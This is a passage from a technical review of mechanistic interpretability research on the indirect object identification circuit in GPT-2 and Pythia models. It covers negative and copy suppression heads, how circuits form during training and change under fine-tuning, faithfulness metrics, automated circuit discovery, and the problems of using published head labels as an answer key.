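The researchers suspect the model fails because of the order of its layers. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the information about which object the question is about may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use. If so, a deeper model with more inhibition heads in later layers might do better without any help.

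These patching steps cannot identify backup name movers, because that would require removing the name movers first. The comparison therefore supports a general role for copying heads but provides little evidence about whether the same backups would respond on another task.

### A negative head that helps

In GPT-2 medium, negative head 19.1 attends to the second "John" in IOI sentences and lowers John's score. In the search for heads that act directly on the output, it was the most important head for getting the right answer. Negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small instead attend to "Mary" and make the model less likely to answer correctly.

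The heads that influence where head 19.1 attends are also mostly different from those that influence the movers. When the researchers patched paths into 19.1's query, the heads that mattered were 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9. In GPT-2 small, the name movers cause the negative heads to attend to Mary. The separate inputs in GPT-2 medium would allow 19.1 to attend to John while the movers attend to Mary.

The researchers suggest that a larger model can keep these two signals separate. That might be right, but GPT-2 small and medium are only two models, and they also differ in their random initialization. These results don't make clear whether head 19.1 performs copy suppression. It lowers the score of the token it attends to, which is the last step of copy suppression, but it would also have to be attending to John because earlier layers predict John.

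### How one mechanism can hurt or help

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, also found that copy suppression heads were helpful in Pythia. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used a gradient method to estimate the importance of every connection and kept the smallest set of connections that retained at least 80% of the model's performance. The IOI circuits contained name movers and copy suppression heads, and both pushed the output towards the right name.

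Their explanation is that Pythia already predicts both names strongly by the time these heads act, so the heads lower the more repeated one. In GPT-2 small, the name movers have already written mostly Mary, so the negative name movers suppress Mary.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head divides all its attention between the names and lowers a name's logit by 3 times the attention it pays to that name:

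| Invented case | Attention to Mary | Attention to both mentions of John | Change in Mary's logit | Change in John's logit | Effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers mainly predict Mary | 0.80 | 0.20 | −2.4 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Earlier layers predict both equally | 0.33 | 0.67 | −1.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |

In the second row, each mention gets the same attention, so John, who is mentioned twice, gets twice as much as Mary. The head follows the same rule in both rows, but it hurts performance in the first and helps in the second. Whether a copy suppression head counts as "negative" on IOI therefore depends on what the model predicts by the time the head acts.

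This can't be the whole explanation for every suppressing head in Pythia. Head 8.9, the suppressing head that Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia-160M, attends almost entirely to the second mention of John. A head that lowered John's score just because his name occurs twice should attend to both mentions, so head 8.9 must also respond to something about the position or the repetition.

Tigges and colleagues also used fairly loose criteria for copy suppression heads and name movers. A copy suppression head had to have a direct effect on the output and score above 10% on the ablation test that gave 76.9% for head 10.7. Many late heads in GPT-2 small score above 50% on parts of that test without being known for copy suppression. For name movers, the threshold was a copy score of 10%, while an average head in GPT-2 small can score almost 20%. The direct effect on the output makes the labels more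 credible, but some heads may fit them only roughly.

### Which findings carry over to larger models

Tigges and colleagues found that the IOI circuit has much the same structure in all the Pythia models they checked, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The name movers rely on S-inhibition heads, which in turn rely on induction heads and usually on duplicate token heads, though the smallest model lacks the latter. In every model, name movers and copy suppression heads together account for more than 70% of the attention heads' total direct effect on the output.

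Larger models tend to spread each role over more heads and seem less likely to use the same heads for different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compares the ten most important heads for IOI with the ten most important for Colored Objects in the two largest GPT-2 models. The two tasks share five of these heads in GPT-2 Large, all of them mover heads, and none in GPT-2 XL.

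In GPT-2 XL, none of the ten most important IOI heads is among the ten most important for Colored Objects. Five of them still play the same role in both tasks, so they aren't specialised for names. Four are movers, and the fifth, head 39.9, is a negative mover. Comparing lists of top heads can therefore underestimate how similarly a model handles two tasks, especially when many of its heads could do the same job. This analysis was preliminary and looked only at the last step of each circuit.

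A role can also move from one head to another within a model. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed roughly the same. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help other heads take over, but they leave the question open. "Name mover" is therefore a more stable label for a step in the computation than for a particular head.

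### When the roles appear

The developers of the Pythia models saved 154 checkpoints of each model, from the random starting weights to the end of training at 300 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in the circuit at every checkpoint. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned the task. Copy suppression heads appeared in the same period, but how fast they developed and how strong they became varied more from model to model.

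Model size made little difference to this timing. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same rate as the one with 160 million. Tigges and colleagues suggest that how fast the heads can form may limit how fast a model learns the task. All the Pythia models in their study were trained on the same data, so the timing could equally depend on how often this kind of copying helps predict the training text.

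The scores show when heads with a given behaviour exist, but not whether those heads already improve the model's predictions. A head that copies names well would make the predictions worse if nothing yet kept it from copying the wrong name.

### A period of worse-than-chance answers

Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia models go through such a stage. They compared only the logits of the two names, so chance accuracy was 50%. Accuracy in the 160-million-parameter model fell to 31.7% at training step 2,000 and then recovered almost completely. The lowest accuracy was 29.3% at step 2,000 for the 410-million-parameter model and 36.3% at step 1,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

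Each step covers 2.1 million tokens, so the low points come after about 2 to 4 billion tokens, which is also when Tigges and colleagues saw name movers begin to appear.

The model was still improving overall, as its average loss on ordinary text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. At its low point, the 160-million-parameter model gave the wrong name, John, a higher probability than Mary, but both were unlikely, at 2.4% and 1.2%. On almost 99% of prompts, its top prediction was neither name.

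The drop also occurred in nine other training runs of the same size, which had different random seeds, starting weights or orderings of the data. Their accuracy at the low point averaged 27.7%. The original model's accuracy also dropped on other prompts, to 34.2% with new names and sentence templates and to 2.9% on 34 hand-written sentences with more varied grammar.

### Testing whether copying causes the errors

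Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that weakened the model's preference for the right name. They replaced each head's output in turn, selected the heads whose replacement strengthened that preference, and then checked the selection on separate prompts. In the 160-million-parameter model, this left 21 of 144 heads.

The researchers replaced each of these heads' outputs with that head's average output over sentences in which no name repeats. They used averages because the output from another sentence could insert one of that sentence's names, which could improve the result without showing that the original output was harmful. They built the averages from one group of names and templates and measured the effect on another.

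Replacing the selected heads improved the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.29 in the 410-million one and 0.38 in the 1-billion one. The smallest model's logit difference at its low point was −0.75. As a control, the researchers used 200 sets of other heads from the same layers, matched for how they attend to the names and how strongly they write. On new prompts, the selected heads had an effect of 1.09, while none of the matched sets exceeded 0.06.

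These results show that the heads are harmful, but a head could favour John without copying his name. To test for copying, the researchers replaced only the information that the heads read at the first "John" with the corresponding information from a sentence that had a different name there. They left the second "John" unchanged. In the 160-million-parameter model, John's logit fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's logit rose by 2.26, which shows that the heads copy whichever name they read.

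Simple copying explains the model's preference for the repeated name better than the idea that the model detects that the two mentions match and gives the name an extra boost. With such a boost, two mentions should raise John's score by more than the sum of what each does alone, but they raised it by less in all the models tested.

Head 4.6 of Pythia-160M became a name mover by Tigges and colleagues' test at about 4 billion training tokens, almost exactly when the model's accuracy was lowest. Dahiya and Blondin found that at that point it was one of the five heads writing most strongly toward the repeated name. So a head that passes the test can initially move the wrong name.

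Some of the harmful heads seem to become useful later. Dahiya and Blondin followed the selected group through the rest of training in the 160-million-parameter model, and its overall effect eventually changed from harmful to helpful. The simplest explanation is that the heads keep copying while other components learn to direct them to the right name, but this is a guess because the group's weights and inputs both change during training.

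### Suppression comes later

To find the head that helps most at the end of training, Dahiya and Blondin replaced every head one at a time and took the one whose loss reduced the logit difference most. In the 160-million-parameter model this was head 8.9. They then followed the same head back through the earlier checkpoints:

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect along John's unembedding direction |
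|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.59 |
| 143,000 (end) | 93.4% | −6.22 |

Head 8.9 was nearly inactive when accuracy was lowest, as were the corresponding heads in the two larger models. Head 8.9 became active within the next thousand steps, as accuracy recovered.

The head and the recovery appeared together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. To test this, the researchers replaced the head's weights in the early model with its weights from the end of training and left the rest of the early model unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is about 35% of the improvement the model eventually makes. The equivalent change closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model.

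As a control, transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed between −5% and 11% of the gap. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left accuracy at 36%. The early head therefore differed from the final one in more than the strength of its output, since it had not yet learned where to attend and what to write.

The transplants are strong evidence that this kind of suppression is enough to reverse the early preference, but they don't show that it is the only way the model recovers. Without head 8.9, the fully trained 160-million-parameter model still picks the right name 78% of the time. In the 410-million-parameter model, the transplant closed 68% of the gap, and 88% when it also included eight heads that promote the right name.

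### Whether the suppressors are copy suppression heads

The suppressors in this study might be copy suppression heads, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Dahiya and Blondin selected them for their effect on IOI sentences. The heads attend to John and lower his score, as copy suppression heads would if earlier layers predicted John. But a head that simply detects a repeated name and lowers its score would give the same results.

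The transplant doesn't distinguish these possibilities either. At the low point the early model favours John, so a head that suppresses predicted tokens would suppress John. But John is also the repeated name, so a repetition detector would target John too.

The fully trained model's preference for Mary doesn't settle whether head 8.9 is a copy suppression head. Such a head should attend to Mary if the model already predicts her, and head 8.9 attends almost entirely to John. But the head is in layer 8 of 12 and responds only to what earlier layers have written, and at that point the model might still predict John. Adding a stronger prediction of John or Mary to the head's query, as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7, could settle this by showing whether its attention follows. Running the head on ordinary text would also help, because a copy suppression head should act on many words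 there that aren't repeated names.

### The same order in other model families

Dahiya and Blondin also examined two GPT-2 models that researchers at Stanford trained independently. At training step 1,500, both models gave the repeated name a higher logit than the other name. Replacing the output of the first MLP with its output on a sentence without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other. Replacing the output of the head that would later matter most had almost no effect then, but at the end of training it lowered the logit difference by 1.93 and 1.51.

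The researchers call these two heads suppressors as well. However, replacing a name mover could also cause the largest fall in the logit difference, so this selection by itself doesn't show how the two heads help. One of them is head 10.7, which helps in its own model, while head 10.7 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small hurts. Head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, even when the models have the same architecture.

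For larger models, the study examines a token position rather than individual heads. In Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the second "John", over several layers, with the stream from a sentence without a repeated name. This raised the logit difference by 0.84 and 0.43 at the models' low points during training, but lowered it by about 4 in both models at the end. A similar reversal occurred in OLMo-1B, from another model family, although the early improvement was only 0.04.

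So information about the second "John" changes from harmful to essential in all these models. This fits the account in which a mechanism that uses the repetition correctly replaces early copying. The change doesn't show that the larger models have suppressing heads like 8.9, because replacing the whole stream at one position disrupts everything later heads might read there.

### What fine-tuning changes

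Further training on a particular task can also change the roles. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the dataset) in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025). The logit difference rose from about 3.6 to 6.3 after one epoch, 11.6 after three and 26.8 after 100.

Most of the gain came from heads that were already in the circuit. Name mover 9.9, for example, attended less to John than before and wrote more strongly toward Mary. In the circuit the researchers found after three epochs, heads outside the original circuit contributed 2.2 of the logit difference of 11.5. After a hundred epochs, they contributed 0.4 of 26.7.

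Backup head 10.10 became a name mover during fine-tuning. Its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 within three epochs, and the relation between its attention and its output became similar to that in the original name movers. The head already resembled a name mover before fine-tuning. This suggests that, at least for this head, a backup differs from a name mover partly in strength, and a little training can remove that difference.

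The negative name movers also became stronger, even after long training on sentences where they only make the prediction worse. If they suppress whatever the model predicts, a stronger prediction of Mary should make them suppress that name more, without any change in their own weights. Training may also do little to remove them, because when the logit difference in favour of Mary is already 11, increasing it further barely reduces the loss.

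Chhabra and colleagues also tried to damage the mechanism with misleading data. In one dataset, they replaced the correct final name with a random one that didn't appear in the sentence, so copying any name from the context was always wrong. After three epochs, the name movers could no longer copy the indirect object, and the researchers traced this damage to S-inhibition.

The damaged model still showed a little of the original behaviour. On a sentence whose right answer was "Mary", that name had a logit of 21.70, compared with 21.40 for "Elizabeth" and 21.34 for "Melissa". The lead of 0.30 makes "Mary" only about 1.35 times as probable as "Elizabeth", a name that was not in the sentence. The preference weakened further with more training.

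Chhabra and colleagues report that the damage came from changes to heads already in the circuit, and that no new mechanism formed to oppose them. When they fine-tuned the damaged model on correct sentences, it recovered the original mechanisms within a few epochs, which they call "neuroplasticity". The quick recovery suggests that the misleading data had disrupted the old mechanism without erasing it, though a model that can already process names and sentences might also relearn such a simple task quickly from scratch.

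## Whether the labelled heads make up a complete circuit

If these 26 heads make up the whole circuit, GPT-2 small should complete IOI sentences in much the same way when every other head contributes only its average output. Wang and colleagues tested this using three criteria they call faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The circuit did well on the easier tests but failed the hardest one.

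### The three criteria

All three criteria use the same score. For a set of heads *C*, let F(*C*) be the average logit difference after replacing the output of every head outside *C* with its mean. For the full model *M*, F(*M*) is 3.56.

A circuit is faithful if it scores about as well as the model:

faithfulness gap = |F(*M*) − F(*C*)|

It is complete if the two still score alike after an experimenter removes the same heads from both. This has to hold for every set *K* of heads in the circuit:

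incompleteness = |F(*C* without *K*) − F(*M* without *K*)|

It is minimal if every head *v* in the circuit matters in at least one situation, meaning that for some *K* the following number is large:

minimality score = |F(*C* without *K* and *v*) − F(*C* without *K*)|

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between faithfulness and completeness with a model that contains two identical sub-circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and combines them with a logical OR, so its answer is right if either one works. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A researcher who finds only *C*₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit, because *C*₁ alone scores 1, as does the full model. But the circuit is incomplete, because removing *C*₁ from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the model still scores 1 using *C*₂.

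The minimality test is meant to exclude heads that do nothing, and it needs the set *K* because of the same redundancy. If a circuit contains both *C*₁ and *C*₂, removing one part of *C*₁ doesn't change the score as long as *C*₂ works. Once *C*₂ has been removed, removing that part lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the part passes the test.

### How the circuit scored

The circuit's score is 0.46 below the model's, so it reaches 87% of the model's logit difference.

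Completeness is harder to test, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues chose the sets to remove in three ways. They drew ten sets at random, removed whole classes such as the name movers, and ran a greedy search that built up *K* one head at a time. At each step the search drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and added one to *K*. They describe the search as picking the head that widened the gap most, but the printed algorithm picks the head that changes the circuit's own score most, which may just be a notation error.

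"Interpretability in the Wild" reports only small gaps between the model's score and the circuit's when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed from both. The greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's score. (The circuit's faithfulness figure is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.) A gap of about that size would arise if, for example, the model still scored 3.3 without those heads and the circuit scored 0.2.

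Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing, because most of these sets mixed heads from several classes. They list four of the sets, each with four to seven heads. All four contain at least one previous token head and one induction head, and three contain head 10.7. Perhaps the circuit lacks some of the heads that help detect the repeated name, but four sets are too few to tell.

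### Why a simpler circuit is more faithful

Wang and colleagues also built a "naive" circuit from the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and none is a negative or backup name mover. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was within 0.46.

The naive circuit's good faithfulness score probably comes from errors that cancel. It leaves out the negative heads, which raises its score, and it also leaves out heads that help, which lowers it. Without the two negative heads, the full circuit scores 4.07, well above the model's 3.56. Also removing induction head 5.9 lowers the score to 3.33. If faithfulness were the only criterion, one would still have to prefer the naive circuit and drop both labels.

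The naive circuit does poorly on tests of completeness. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes from both the model and the naive circuit, the model scored much higher. This is expected if the removed set contains the name movers, because the naive circuit then has no copying heads left, while the model still has its backups. However, the greedy search found similarly large gaps from the model for both the naive and the full circuit, so the full circuit is better only on the random and whole-class tests.

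The argument works less well for the negative heads. *K* can contain only heads from the circuit under test, so the test never removes a negative head that the circuit leaves out. As an invented example, suppose that head A adds 4 to the logit difference, suppressor N subtracts 1 and weak copier B adds 1, and that no head's effect depends on the others. The model scores 4. A circuit containing only A also scores 4, and removing A lowers both scores to 0. The circuit passes both tests although it omits two heads that affect the output. Adding N would lower the circuit's score to 3 and make it less faithful.

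In GPT-2 small the negative heads respond to the name movers, so leaving them out of the circuit should widen some of the gaps. But the gaps are indirect evidence that 10.7 and 11.10 are negative name movers. The main evidence comes from path patching and the heads' OV weights, and it would be just as strong if the naive circuit had passed every completeness test.

### How much each head contributes

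To test minimality, Wang and colleagues had to find a set *K* for each head that made that head's contribution visible. For most heads, they used the other heads in the same class. The table gives the smallest and largest change in the circuit's score within each class.

| Class | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.45 (3.0) | 1.30 (0.1) |
| Induction | 0.24 (5.8) | 1.15 (5.5) |
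| Previous token | 0.44 (2.2) | 0.97 (4.11) |
| Negative name mover | 0.80 (11.10) | 0.94 (10.7) |
| S-inhibition | 0.19 (7.3) | 0.77 (8.10) |
| Backup name mover | 0.04 (9.0 and 11.9) | 0.42 (11.2) |
| Name mover | 0.20 (9.6) | 0.36 (9.9) |

Every head passes, but only because the threshold is low. Wang and colleagues count a change of at least 1% of the model's score as nontrivial, and the smallest change, 0.04, is 1.1%. Five of the eight backup heads change the score by less than 0.20, and only after the name movers have been removed from the circuit. A 5% threshold would exclude heads 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2 and 11.9.

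The name movers also have small scores, which is surprising because these heads write the answer. Wang and colleagues removed them one after another. Removing 9.9 lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.26, and removing 10.0 as well lowered it to 1.91. Removing 9.6 next raised it to 2.11.

Removing 9.6 in this step improved the circuit's performance. The circuit still contained the backup and negative heads, so other heads probably compensated by slightly more than 9.6 had been contributing. The formula takes the absolute value of the change, so the rise counts in favour of keeping 9.6, just as a fall would. A minimality score can therefore show that a head affects the circuit, but not that it plays the role its label describes.

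The table also doesn't quite match the headline result. The first removal starts from the complete circuit, so F(*C*) should be 2.62, or 74% of the model's score. But the faithfulness gap of 0.46 implies that F(*C*) is 3.10. The two values may come from different samples of sentences or different averages.

These figures also give a rough check on the claim that removing whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. Removing the three name movers lowered the full model's score by 5%, to about 3.38. The circuit without them scores 2.11, so the gap is about 1.27, more than a third of the model's ordinary score. Part of that gap was there already, because the circuit scored only 2.62 with the name movers in place. But removing them also lowered the circuit's score more (by 0.51) than the model's (by 0.18), as one would expect if the eight backup heads provide only part of the compensation.

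### How the score depends on the test

A circuit's score depends on what "removing everything else" means. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then measured the IOI circuit's faithfulness again, as a percentage of the model's logit difference, while varying the test in ways that all seem reasonable:

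| Change to the original test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use outputs from single sentences instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Consistently lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first | Higher |
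| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The circuit scored 87% in the original test. Switching from ablating whole heads to ablating connections matters most, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the specified positions, which best matches that description, and got a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred Mary more strongly than the model did. A speculative explanation is that head 10.7 suppresses Mary only if it receives the name movers' prediction, so a list of connections that omits this route would weaken the suppression.

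The order of averaging matters because the model's logit difference is small on some prompts. Suppose the model scores 5 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 4 and 2. Both average 3, so the circuit gets 100% if the scores are averaged first. But the percentages for the two prompts are 80% and 200%, which average 140%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

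They also found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while doing much better on some prompts and much worse on others. They recommend reporting the worst cases too.

### What automated searches find

Researchers have also tried to find circuits without choosing heads by hand. ACDC, the method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), works backwards from the output through the network's connections. It replaces the value each connection carries with the value from an altered sentence, and deletes the connection if this changes the result by less than a chosen threshold.

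According to the appendix of the original ACDC paper, the main IOI circuit that ACDC found lacks the negative name movers and the previous token heads. With logit difference as the measure, ACDC didn't find the negative heads at any threshold. This makes sense, since cutting off head 10.7 raises the logit difference and so looks like an improvement. The July 2026 overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* nevertheless reports that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for tasks such as IOI.

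KL divergence works better because it registers any change in the model's probabilities, including one in favour of Mary. With this measure and a low threshold, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 connections, including some from 10.7 and 11.10. It also kept many heads that aren't in the original circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The ACDC researchers call these heads extraneous, but given the completeness results, some of them may belong in the circuit.

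The size of the circuit also depends on how faithful it has to be. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 small further on ordinary text and ranked its 32,491 connections by their estimated effect on IOI. He then kept more and more of them until the circuit reached a given share of the model's performance:

| Target | Connections needed |
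|---|---|
| 70% | 512 |
| 85% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 |

Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so the number of connections needed could be somewhat lower. But in his tests, going from 85% to 95% meant expanding the circuit from about 3% of the connections to nearly half. Another version of the model, which he trained to resist small disturbances to its input, needed only 2,000 connections to reach 95%, so the task itself doesn't require such a steep rise. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the original 87%, because Elimadi ablated connections and used sentences with the two names swapped.

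An automated search can also return different circuits for the same behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and obtained 75 circuits across five Pythia models.

The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but this may not mean that the model copies them by different mechanisms. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with equally common tokens also gave different circuits. To check the tests, the researchers applied them to small models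 trained to use two different rules, and the tests detected a difference.

This shows that more than one circuit can pass a search's criteria, but the task wasn't IOI, so it doesn't show that another set of heads could replace the 26. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fall into families.

The study also found that keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, rather than only the selected ones, could raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found the opposite, with whole-head ablation giving a lower score than ablation of individual connections. The measures differ, since the share of a logit difference can exceed 100% but accuracy can't. The extra connections may also help the model copy in the first task but feed suppression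 in the IOI task.

### The labels as an answer key

Researchers often check new methods against the IOI circuit because it is well known. A method appears to work if it finds the same heads or describes them in the same way. This check is reasonable only if the published list of heads is right and could not have influenced the method's results.

Miller and colleagues show how the first assumption can fail even when researchers know exactly how a model works. They studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had built by compiling a program into its weights. One connection carries only information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation preserves it, because the positions are the same in every input, so the connection doesn't count. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods that use resample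 ablation, but compared their results with the correct circuit under zero ablation, so all three appeared to make mistakes. When the methods searched over connections and their results were compared with the correct circuit under resample ablation, all three got a perfect score.

The second assumption fails for language models trained on text about the circuit. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on each head and describes its role. A second model, GPT-5, matches each description to a published one. The agent did fairly well on six tasks, including IOI. But when the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it experimental results, it listed most of the heads from memory.

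The researchers write that Claude recalled all the roles and their heads, but the answer they print gives the right class for only 16 of the 18 heads in their answer key. It omits both negative name movers and wrongly lists 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate token heads. Besides wrongly describing 10.7 as a subject suppressor, GPT-5's answer omits name mover 10.0, mislabels 7.6 as an S-inhibition head and mislabels two of the duplicate token heads as previous token heads.

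To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. The agent must therefore have used the results to some extent, since scrambling them would not have affected answers based on memory alone. Its resistance to smaller amounts of noise could come from memory or from patterns still visible in the data.

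Agreement can also hide mistakes in an explanation. In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 promotes the person who isn't acting, that it works only for human names, and that it carries structural information instead of a name's identity. The first claim fits the name mover label, but the last conflicts with evidence that the head copies whichever name it attends to. A judge choosing among six descriptions would presumably still pick "name mover" and mark the answer correct.

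The agent isn't always at fault when it disagrees with the answer key. The key for Pythia-160M lists head 2.6 as a previous token head, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The same key lists head 8.9 as a copy suppression head, although it could also be a head that detects repeated names.

The backups make the IOI answer key especially uncertain, because Wang and colleagues used an arbitrary threshold to choose the eight backup heads. Haklay and colleagues leave out all eight, so their key has 18 heads instead of 26. Suppose a method finds those 18 heads plus 11.2 and 11.6. Its output has no missed heads and two false positives when scored against the 18-head key, but seven missed heads and one false positive when scored against the 26-head key. The remaining false positive, 11.6, may well be a real backup.

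Matching the full list of backup heads mainly shows that a method reproduces the original threshold. If the method had no access to the published answer, its agreement on heads such as 9.9 and 10.7 is more informative, because several independent kinds of evidence support those heads' roles.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped the QK and OV circuits of each pair of heads separately and checked whether swaps within a class changed the predictions less than swaps between classes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published IOI classes scored 0.21, and random groupings of the same heads scored −0.28 on average. The classes are better than chance but not sharply separated. The test covered only the 18 heads in the key, so it provides no evidence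 on whether the eight backups belong together.
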